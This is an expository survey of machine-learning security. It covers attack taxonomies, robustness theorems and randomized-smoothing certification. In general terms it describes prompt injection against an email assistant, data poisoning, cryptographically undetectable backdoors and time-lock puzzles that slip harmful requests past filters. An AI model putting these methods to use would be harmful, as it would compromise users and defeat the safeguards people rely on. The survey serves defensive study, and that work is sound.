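# Intrinsic security of machine-learning systems: what determines it and how it is assessed

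## What intrinsic security means and how attacks are described

Intrinsic security is how well an AI system resists attack because of how its makers built the model, gathered the training data and wrote the software. It excludes protection from filters, monitors and access rules added around the finished system.

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam, and a language model learns from a very large body of text. This exposes the system to attacks that ordinary software doesn't face. An attacker can tamper with the examples or search for an input that the system gets wrong, even if the code has no bugs.

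Researchers took up the problem well before chatbots built on large language models existed. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) had in mind spam filters and systems that watch network traffic for signs of a break-in, called intrusion detectors. They asked whether an attacker could slip a particular attack past an intrusion detector, and whether an attacker could make the detector so unreliable that its administrators would switch it off. In a 2010 journal article, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used "secure learning" for algorithms that perform well under adversarial conditions, and asked how to establish that a given system qualifies.

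### A term without a settled meaning

The phrase "intrinsic security" is newer than the question it addresses, and writers use it for different things. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of AI governance, uses it for the properties of a model that determine whether it behaves reliably, stably and transparently before external safeguards are applied. The survey includes four topics under the term: vulnerability to attack, robustness to changed conditions, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and interpretability (how far people can inspect why a model produced an output). It doesn't quite keep to this definition, because the defences it lists under intrinsic security include filters that screen inputs and outputs while the model runs, and those look like external safeguards.

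McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) use "intrinsic" in a different sense in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, written at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a machine-learning security research group. They separate the risks created by an attacker's deliberate acts from "intrinsic design flaws", which well-meaning engineers introduce by mistake. "Intrinsic" here refers to the origin of a flaw, and an attacker can still exploit it.

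The third and broadest usage appears in Chinese governance documents. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), written by TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, has a category of "inherent safety risks" arising from models, data and systems. The category includes adversarial attacks, poisoned data and backdoors in development toolkits, but also bias, hallucination, unlawful data collection and foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips. Version 2.0 (September 2025) kept the inherent and application risks and added "derivative" ones, such as job losses and energy use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, lists bias, robustness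 and adversarial attacks together as technical issues, and poisoning and privacy leakage as data risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that version 2.0 is not binding, but they expect it to feed into technical standards.

A version 3.0 now exists, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists its categories as endogenous, application and derivative risks. "Inherent" and "endogenous" appear to translate the same Chinese term. Gui (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance and Development Trend Research*, uses "endogenous" about as loosely, to cover properties that include stability, explainability and transparency.

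The overlap between these schemes is smaller than the shared vocabulary suggests:

| Problem | Jiang and colleagues | TC260, version 1.0 | Resistance to attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | intrinsic | inherent | included |
| Backdoors | intrinsic | inherent | included |
| Flaws in software toolkits | no heading of its own | inherent | included |
| Leakage of private data to an attacker | derivative | inherent | included |
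| Hallucination with no attacker present | intrinsic | inherent | left out |
| Opaque inner workings | intrinsic | inherent | left out |
| Bias | derivative | inherent | left out |

From here on, "intrinsic security" has the meaning given in the last column. Hallucination and opacity matter, but a developer could halve a model's rate of false statements without making it any harder to attack, and a score that combined the two would show an improvement in security. McGraw and colleagues object that an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure, so ordinary reliability is part of the subject. They may be right, but this is a claim about what causes security, and testing it requires first measuring reliability and resistance to attack separately.

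### The model, the system and the safeguards around it

An email assistant built on a language model can read a person's inbox, summarise it, draft replies and send them. The model is a large set of numbers fixed by training, together with the procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A cleverly worded message can mislead the model. Someone may also have planted examples in the training data that taught it a hidden habit. The software libraries that open attachments can contain an ordinary programming flaw, which an attacker can exploit without deceiving the model. Broad tool permissions add to the risk, because if the assistant can forward any message to any address, a small lapse by the model can leak the whole inbox.

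All of those belong to the system. Suppose the company also runs a scanner that discards suspicious messages before the assistant sees them, and requires the user to confirm each outgoing email. These are outside safeguards, because the company could switch them off and still have the same assistant. They may protect the user more than anything inside the system does, but they don't show how well the assistant would resist attacks without them.

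The line between a system's construction and its safeguards isn't always clear. If the developer never gave an assistant the ability to write to strangers, that limit is part of its construction. If the assistant can write such messages but a separate program blocks them, the block is a safeguard. The user may notice no difference, but a tester measuring intrinsic security has to say which arrangement was in place and whether it was switched on.

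### Threat models

A claim that a system is secure should specify the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. For the email assistant, one threat model might be a stranger who can send a single message, knows nothing about the model and wants a copy of last month's invoices. Another might be a supplier of training data who has months to carry out an attack. The same assistant could resist the stranger well and the supplier poorly.

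Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes. The first is whether an attack changes what the system learns (causative) or only probes the trained system (exploratory). The second is how specific the target is, on a continuous range from one chosen case to any error the attacker can find. The third is whether the attack violates integrity, by getting something harmful accepted, or availability, by causing so many mistakes that people stop using the system.

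Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute directly which changes to an input will push the output toward an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and observe its outputs, or prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. Jiang and colleagues call white-box attacks powerful but less realistic against deployed systems. How realistic they are depends a good deal on the system, since anyone can download and inspect an open-weight model. The particular application can also constrain the attacker, and Huang, Joseph and colleagues discuss such constraints separately in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

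### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A standard formal definition for images uses a picture x, its correct label y, and a perturbation budget epsilon, which is the largest change allowed. The attacker looks for a picture x′ within distance epsilon of x that the model labels as something other than y. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel, a small epsilon yields a picture that most people couldn't tell from the original. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a budget. Jiang and colleagues describe a shift from these small numerical changes towards changes of meaning, tampering with physical objects, and attacks that combine images with text. A small change is hard to define for text, since adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

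Data poisoning targets the training data, before the model exists. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a widely used filter, SpamBayes, useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. With a more focused attack, they stopped victims from receiving particular emails. An older theorem by Kearns and Li, which Barreno and colleagues cite, shows that for any learner to keep its error rate within a limit e, the attacker must in general control less than e/(1 + e) of the training points, or just under 4.8% for an error rate of 5%. Staying below that threshold doesn't guarantee that the learner will meet the limit, as the spam filter's failure at 1% suggests. A backdoor is a stealthier result of tampering, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model does well on ordinary tests because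 they don't contain the trigger.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and the harm usually falls on someone else.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model acts on them against the user's interest. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is to work on as one run of text, with no firm barrier between instructions and content. Usage of this term also varies. Jiang and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around safety mechanisms, which others would call jailbreaking. The distinction matters because a model could refuse every dangerous request from its user and still obey instructions in a stranger's email.

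Extraction attacks take either the model or its data. An attacker can rebuild a working copy of the model from its answers. Confidential data is also exposed because, as McGraw and colleagues explain, training builds some aspects of it into the model, and an attacker can extract some of it through what looks like normal use. A stolen copy of the model also makes other attacks easier, since it turns a black-box problem into something close to a white-box one.

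### Two measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker goes after each one within the perturbation budget. The strict definition counts an input only if no permitted change to it causes an error. Nobody can try every permitted change to a picture, so experimenters run the strongest attack they have and count the survivors. The published figure is therefore normally an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. (Intrinsic robustness, a term that looks confusingly similar, is the highest value that any classifier of a given family could reach on given data.)

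Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated rules. The rate depends heavily on those rules. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 400 of those 950. Robust accuracy is 55%. The attack success rate is 42% when measured over the images the classifier originally labeled correctly, or 40% over the whole set. For language models, the gap can be far wider. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden goals, and 50 attempts succeed across 40 goals, the rate is 5% by attempt and 40% by goal.

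Jiang and colleagues want testers to report performance on ordinary inputs alongside performance under attack, because neither is very informative alone. A model that refuses everything, for example, has a jailbreak success rate of zero.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the tester didn't know enough to beat it. Cryptographers faced the same problem, and in 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole design and lacks only the key. Barreno and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning, without naming him, when they described treating the learning algorithm as common knowledge as standard security practice. They also doubted that hiding the training set helps much, since an attacker usually knows something about the problem already.

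Testers follow the principle to rule out one of the two explanations for a failed attack. If they know exactly how a defence works and design an attack to defeat it (an adaptive attack), a failure can't be due to ignorance of the design, though it may still be due to a lack of skill, time or computing power.

The parallel with ciphers is imperfect because a cipher has a short key that its owner can change quickly, while a trained model has no obvious counterpart. Researchers must therefore choose how much to assume the attacker knows. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of one classic kind of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows both the algorithm and the training data. The researchers concede that knowledge of the data is generally unrealistic, but defend the assumption because a real attacker could gather similar data and because the analysis then covers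 the worst case. Such an analysis can overstate the danger from a stranger who can send only one email, but it does not understate what an insider with the assumed access could do.

Barreno and colleagues worked one such case out exactly. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points and treats whatever falls inside as normal. It keeps retraining, and admits only new points that it has classed as normal. The attacker knows all this and wants the detector to accept something well outside the sphere. So they submit points at the very edge, on the side facing the target, and the average creeps towards it. If the detector started with N honest points, the k-th hostile point moves the average by 1/(N + k) of a radius. M such steps add up to at most ln(1 + M/N) radii, and moving the sphere by D radii therefore takes at least

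M = N(e^D − 1)

hostile points. Starting from 1,000 honest points, a shift of one radius needs about 1,720 and a shift of two radii about 6,390.

That result does not depend on a tester's skill, but it comes from a toy detector, which they offered only as an illustration. They left measurement for realistic systems as an open problem and warned that if an algorithm is scored against one type of attack, adversaries will devise types that the evaluation missed.

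*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes a procedure for measuring how secure a classifier is. The designer specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and power to alter data, then simulates the data that such an attacker would produce and records how far the classifier's performance drops. The paper applies the procedure to spam filtering, biometric identity checks and intrusion detection. The result is only as good as the simulated attacker, but others can dispute the assumptions because they are written down.

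### Three supposed causes

Advice on building secure AI systems tends to credit three things, and so far they are best treated as hypotheses.

Robust algorithms are one proposed source of intrinsic security. Barreno and colleagues suggested penalising needlessly complex rules during training, so that an attacker has less to exploit, but described their proposals as speculative. For image models, Jiang and colleagues rate adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) as the most effective defence, though they also find that defences tuned to fixed attacks often weaken against adaptive or unfamiliar ones. If the algorithm does affect intrinsic security, two models trained on the same data by different methods should differ in how well they withstand the same well-informed attack.

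McGraw and colleagues "go out on a limb" and call data the most important aspect of securing a machine-learning system. Experimenters can check this by tampering with known amounts of training data and measuring the effect, or by cleaning a dataset and attacking a model trained on it. Sheehan and Singer highlight the concern in China's version 2.0 that defects in an open base model could spread to the many systems that people build on it.

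TC260 recommends secure development standards to remove flaws and increase robustness. If the hypothesis is correct, teams with such standards ship systems with fewer exploitable faults. This prediction is the hardest of the three to test, because a system with no recorded breach may never have faced a serious attack.

The causes also overlap, so an investigator could reasonably blame any of several for the same attack. Poisoned training examples, for instance, are a fault in the data, but a lapse in practice probably let them in, and a less sensitive algorithm might have been unaffected.

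## Mathematical limits on how robust a model can be

Some researchers have tried to prove how much robustness is possible with any training method. A proof covers every attacker who fits its assumptions, including attackers nobody has thought of, so it can settle questions that experiments leave open. But the assumptions have to be simple enough to reason about, and much of the research since the first proofs has gone into checking whether real data satisfy them.

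### Adversarial risk and intrinsic robustness

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, set out the two definitions that this line of work relies on. Suppose inputs follow a probability distribution μ, f is a classifier, and f* is the rule that gives every input its correct label. The ordinary risk of f is the probability that it disagrees with f* on a random input. Its adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a mislabelled point nearby:

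AdvRisk_ε(f, f*) = Pr[ some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ f*(x′) ]

With ε = 0 this is just the error rate. The intrinsic robustness of a family F of classifiers is what remains after subtracting the lowest adversarial risk in the family:

Rob_ε(F, f*) = 1 − inf { AdvRisk_ε(f, f*) : f in F }

Intrinsic robustness is therefore a property of a family of classifiers and a data distribution, not of any one system. It depends heavily on the family chosen. The perfect rule f* has an adversarial risk of zero under this definition, so a family that included it would have an intrinsic robustness of 100%, leaving nothing to study. Mahloujifar and colleagues take F to be all classifiers that get at least a share α of ordinary inputs wrong, and set α near the error rate of the best existing classifiers. The question is then how much a small error rate must grow under attack.

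### Concentration of measure

Call the set of inputs that f gets wrong its error region, E. An attacker succeeds on an input x exactly when some point of E lies within ε of x. The adversarial risk is therefore the probability of the enlarged region E_ε, made up of E and everything within ε of it. Some regions grow faster than others, and the slowest growth possible defines the concentration function:

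h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

The theorem follows almost at once:

AdvRisk_ε(f, f*) ≥ h(μ, Risk(f, f*), ε)

The bound depends on the classifier only through its error rate, and not separately on its architecture, training method or quantity of data. Mathematicians call a distribution concentrated when h is close to 1 even for small α and ε, which means that nearly all of the distribution lies close to any region with noticeable probability.

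This sounds odd, but it is how a bell curve behaves in many dimensions. In a standard Gaussian distribution each of the d input values varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. As Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, recall, the slowest-growing region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. If Φ(z) is the probability that a single bell-curve value falls below z, then

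h = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

For a classifier with a 1% error rate, the cut lies 2.33 units from the centre, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Enlarging the error region by 2.33 units moves the cut to the centre, so the region covers 50% of inputs. Enlarging it by 4.65 units covers 99%. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a typical Gaussian input with that many values has a length of √3,072, or about 55. A well-chosen change of about 8% of the input's length is therefore enough to raise the classifier's error rate from 1% to 99%.

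The half-space is also the defender's best case. If the same 1% of errors were split equally between opposite ends of the distribution, an expansion of 2.33 would cover about 81% of inputs instead of 50%. Even with a half-space, cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would leave 22% of inputs exposed at that distance. A developer who tested only with random noise of the same length would miss the problem, because nearly all of the noise points in directions that don't affect the classification, and the original error rate would stay at about 1%.

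*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved that, for many distributions, inputs of typical size n have adversarial examples at a distance of order √n. The theorem generalizes earlier results for spheres, Gaussians and strings of bits. As the dimension grows, √n becomes smaller relative to n, so larger inputs require proportionally smaller changes.

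They also applied the argument to data poisoning. They treated a whole training set of m examples as a single point and measured distance by the number of examples swapped. If randomly drawn training sets produce a bad model with some non-negligible probability, almost every training set lies within roughly √m swaps of one that produces a bad model. For a million examples, that is on the order of a thousand swaps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The replacement examples can all carry correct labels, so checking labels wouldn't expose the attack. However, the attacker needs to see the full training set before choosing the swaps, which few outsiders could do.

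A proof that a nearby error exists doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly addresses this with attacks that run in polynomial time (the work grows as a fixed power of the input size) whenever the initial chance of error isn't negligible.

### Whether real images are concentrated

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated h from samples, mainly from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). For budgets that cap the change to each pixel, they grouped the most tightly packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They enlarged that region and counted how many test images it covered.

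This kind of estimate provably converges to the true h as the number of boxes and images grows. Until then, the search tends to overestimate h because it may have missed a slower-growing region.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, they found a region that covered 5.94% of test images and grew to 18.13%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 of the range from black to white, a region covering 1.15% grew to 7.24%. They also matched α to the error rates of published robust classifiers and compared the results:

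| Data and budget | Classifier's ordinary error | Attack success against it | Estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.20% | 10.70% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 1.5 in straight-line distance | 1.00% | 20.00% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 12.70% | 52.96% | 29.21% |

On MNIST with the per-pixel budget, the classifier seemed close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration could not account for a gap of about 24 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration was "not the sole reason" for the weakness of existing classifiers.

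Prescott and colleagues then showed that even these estimates were much too high. They searched among half-spaces instead of boxes, and tested both methods on artificial Gaussian data with a known value of h. When that value was 84.13%, half-spaces gave 84.18%, while every region the older method found expanded to cover the entire sample. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the new method lowered the estimated minimum adversarial risk from 18.13% to 6.28%. On MNIST at 0.3, the estimate fell from 7.24% to 1.75%, so the apparent match in the table probably came from the loose estimate.

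They went further than the 2019 paper and said that concentration is not an important factor on these benchmarks. That seems fair, since their region started at 5.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the attack added about one percentage point. However, they showed only that a suitable error region exists. One could build a classifier with that region by copying f* everywhere else, but nobody has f*, and it's unclear whether any training method would produce a similar one.

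Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, raised a different objection to explanations of this type. A limit that holds for every possible classifier also holds for human vision, yet people usually recognise adversarial images without difficulty. The fragility of current models should therefore come from some difference between them and human vision.

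### Bringing the labels back in

The concentration function ignores labels, so h would stay the same if every photograph were relabelled at random. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) argues that this makes the limit unrealistic, using the example of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The slowest-growing region lies at the outer edge of one cloud, far from the other class, where any sensible classifier gets the answer right. But trained classifiers make their mistakes near the border between the classes.

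They therefore restricted the search to regions where mistakes are plausible, using the disagreement among human labellers as a guide. Let η_y(x) be the share of people who give image x the label y, and let c be the dataset's official label. The label uncertainty of the image is

1 − η_c(x) + max { η_y(x) : y ≠ c }

If 60% of people see a cat, 40% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the official label is "dog", the score is 1.2. A score of 0 means everyone agrees with the label, and 2 means everyone agrees on a different one. The label uncertainty of a region is the average score of its images.

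Zhang and Evans had human labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The mean score was below 0.1 across all the images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust classifiers got wrong. They then re-estimated the limit, requiring the error region to score at least 0.17. For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of at least 8%, the limit was about 82% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 90% when they ignored labels. The best classifier at the time reached 66%.

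An 8% error rate limits robustness to 92% before any attack. By a rough estimate from these figures, concentration lowers that limit by about 2 points and ambiguous images lower it by another 8. Neither explains the remaining 16 points of the shortfall.

I would be wrong to read the 82% as a ceiling that no future model can pass.

The 0.17 threshold comes from the mistakes of existing classifiers, and a model with different mistakes would fall outside the family. The search can also miss slower-growing regions, as the box method did, and a better search would raise the figure.

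### How much data robustness needs

Even if the data distribution allows robust classifiers, learning one may be difficult. Schmidt and colleagues studied this in a simple model with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a d-dimensional vector drawn from a Gaussian centred on yθ, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. Each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). They proved that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%.

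Robustness takes more. If the attacker may change every value by up to ε, the number of examples n that a learner needs lies between

c ε²√d / log d and c′ ε²√d

for constants c and c′. The upper figure holds for budgets up to a quarter, and for very small budgets a single example is still enough. Below the lower figure, every learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack. For a fixed budget, an input with four times as many values needs roughly twice as many examples.

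Ordinary classification can add up thousands of weak clues, so the learner can be unsure about each one and still classify accurately. With d = 3,072 features and a random spread of σ = 4.8 in each, one training example gives about 99% accuracy. The learner's best estimate of the class centre then has values of typical size 0.2, although the true values are around 1. An attacker can make the classes indistinguishable to the learner by subtracting this estimate from inputs of one class and adding it to inputs of the other. These shifts are small compared with the random spread. After 100 examples, the typical shift needed rises to about 0.9 because the attacker must erase more of what the learner has learned.

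The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers, which add up weighted input values, still need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough to make it fully robust. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) adds that when a straight boundary separates the classes by a wide enough margin, the number of examples needn't grow with the dimension.

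Experiments gave similar results. On MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that Schmidt and colleagues needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. On a set of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. This last result supports the view that training data affects intrinsic security. The MNIST result supports a role for the algorithm just as directly, since only the classifier changed.

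### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which no amount of data helps. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label y with probability p, and d weak features, each a Gaussian draw with mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1. The mean shift η is small, on the order of 1/√d. The theorem says that if a classifier has an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against changes of 2η per feature is at most

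δ p / (1 − p)

Suppose p = 95%, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.108 makes them look exactly like weak features from the other class, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack. Any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, so the developer has to choose between high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy.

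Mahloujifar and colleagues reply that the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on how one defines an adversarial example. Tsipras and colleagues count an error when the classifier's answer on the altered input differs from the label of the original. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead compare the answer with the correct label of the altered input, so a perfectly accurate classifier is perfectly robust by definition. The two definitions agree whenever small changes to an input don't change its correct label, which most people assume is true of photographs.

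In the constructed example, the two definitions can give different results. After the attack, nearly all the evidence in the input points to the other class, and one could argue that the input now belongs there. Which definition suits a real system depends on what the attacker wants. If a fraudulent email is still fraudulent after someone edits it, the original label is the one that matters, and accuracy and robustness may still conflict. The theorem shows that this conflict can happen, but not that photographs or emails have the necessary mix of one fairly reliable clue and thousands of fragile ones.

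### Smoothness and the size of the model

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looked at model size. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small L means that small alterations have small effects. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples of d values each, they proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

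L ≥ √(nd/p)

A model with about as many parameters as training examples can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant L is then at least around √d, where d is the number of values in each input. Reducing L to a constant that doesn't depend on d takes about nd parameters, where n is the number of examples. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, that is about 150 million parameters.

The argument uses concentration again. On concentrated data, a smooth function is nearly constant, so the chance that a given smooth function matches n noisy labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

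The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model partly memorises them, fitting them more closely than the noise justifies. It also assumes that the data are concentrated in all d dimensions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to resemble each other, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller and 150 million may be far too high. Size is necessary but not sufficient, since a model with enough parameters can still be very fragile if nothing in its training favours smoothness.

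### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The limits so far concern unintended weaknesses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a dishonest supplier who trains a model for a client could plant a backdoor that the client cannot detect with any efficient test, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In one construction, the tampered model checks each input for a hidden digital signature that only the supplier can produce. If the signature is present, the model gives whatever answer the supplier wants; otherwise it behaves like the honest model. A client who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ. Another construction is hard to detect even when the client can read every parameter, but it works only for certain training methods that begin with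 a large set of random numbers. The supplier draws those numbers from a subtly altered distribution, and telling that distribution apart from the honest one is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

This limits what anyone can learn by inspecting a finished model. A model can pass every test and still have a backdoor that works on almost any input. Formal certificates don't solve this for models of the second kind, because a fast procedure that certified honest models and rejected tampered ones would itself be a test that the theorem rules out. A buyer would need evidence about who trained the model and how, which measurements on the model can't replace. The theorem is only about detection, so an owner might still disable a backdoor without finding it, for instance by retraining the model.

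### Theorems about language models

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, applied similar tools to filters that screen the prompts sent to a language model. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing power to solve it and respond, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. They proved that models with this weakness exist, but acknowledge that the one they constructed may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses that looked contrived have mattered before, and cite one that a thief exploited in 2016 to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

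A filter is a safeguard outside the model, so this theorem doesn't limit intrinsic security. If anything, it makes intrinsic security more important, because Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make the model safe.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly match one target function on harmful inputs and a different one on benign inputs. The functions involved are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness under which two functions that agree on any small patch must agree everywhere on a connected region. If a model matched both targets, they would have to be identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. The proof's weakness is that it doesn't rule out a model that comes very close to both targets, which would be good enough for a developer.

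Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends this result to the guardrails around AI systems. Such a limit would rule out a guarantee covering every case, but developers couldn't use it to determine whether attacks succeed once in ten attempts or once in ten million, or what resources they require.

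### Attacks that have no distance

In the theorems on concentration, data, accuracy and smoothness, an attack is a small change measured by a fixed distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that this definition covers only some attackers, even for images. Putting a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, and tilting a photograph changes nearly every pixel without altering what it shows.

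For text, the closest result is by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, who measure an attack by how many parts of the input it replaces. Their theorem requires the parts to be statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. If this requirement is ignored, the theorem would suggest that replacing about 100 words in a 10,000-word document is enough to cause an error. The number of replaced words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since a text can be completely reworded and still mean the same thing.

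Jailbreaks fit these assumptions even less well. The attacker writes the whole prompt and has no original input to stay close to, so there is no ε to put into the formulas. The poisoning and backdoor results carry over more easily because they don't assume that the attacker makes only small changes to an input.

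## Proofs that a given system resists a given attack

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated bounds can change a system's output. It applies to one finished system, and often to a single input such as one photograph, whereas the theorems on concentration and sample size describe what any classifier could achieve.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because it shows only that one method, as one tester applied it, didn't find an error. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attackers later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A proof covers every change to the input within its bounds, including changes that no known attack would find.

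Robust accuracy measured by attacks is normally too high, and certified accuracy is normally too low, so the true figure lies somewhere between them. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and with a proof that the label holds out to the required distance. It can be too low because a better proof might cover more inputs.

Exact certification methods determine, for each input, whether a harmful change exists. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had made one work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods can handle larger networks, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe input.

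### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new one, g, that decides by vote. To label an image x, g makes many copies of it and adds Gaussian noise to each, shifting every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. It runs f on all the noisy copies and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[ f(x + noise) = c ]

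Suppose the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every image within a straight-line distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The radius would be 1.16 if the vote were 99 to 1, and 0.13 if it were 60 to 40.

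The proof asks how much damage an attacker could do by shifting the whole cloud of noisy copies. That depends on where f makes its mistakes, which nobody knows, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement. All the losing votes then lie beyond a flat cut at right angles to the attacker's shift, which is the same half-space that appears in the theorems on concentration. A shift of length r reduces the winner's share from p_A to

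Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces the winner's vote share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, where the winner can lose. The argument uses only the vote shares and no other information about f, so it works for networks of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that someone who knows only the vote shares can't certify a larger radius.

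Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share, then assumed that all the other votes went to a single rival. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Sampling also caps the radius R at about 4σ, because the lower limit stays slightly under 100% even if all 100,000 copies agree. More noise raises this cap but hides more of the picture.

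The original results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show that trade-off. For a radius of 0.5, the best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 1.0 the figures were 37% and 57%, and for a radius of 3.0 they were 12% and 44%. At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet.

Certifying one image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for the full set of 50,000 test images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). An operator who only wants a label can use 100 copies and get an answer in 0.15 seconds, but g then abstains on 12% of images because the vote is too close to decide. With 10,000 copies, it abstains on 1%. An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to force abstentions, which would be an attack on availability.

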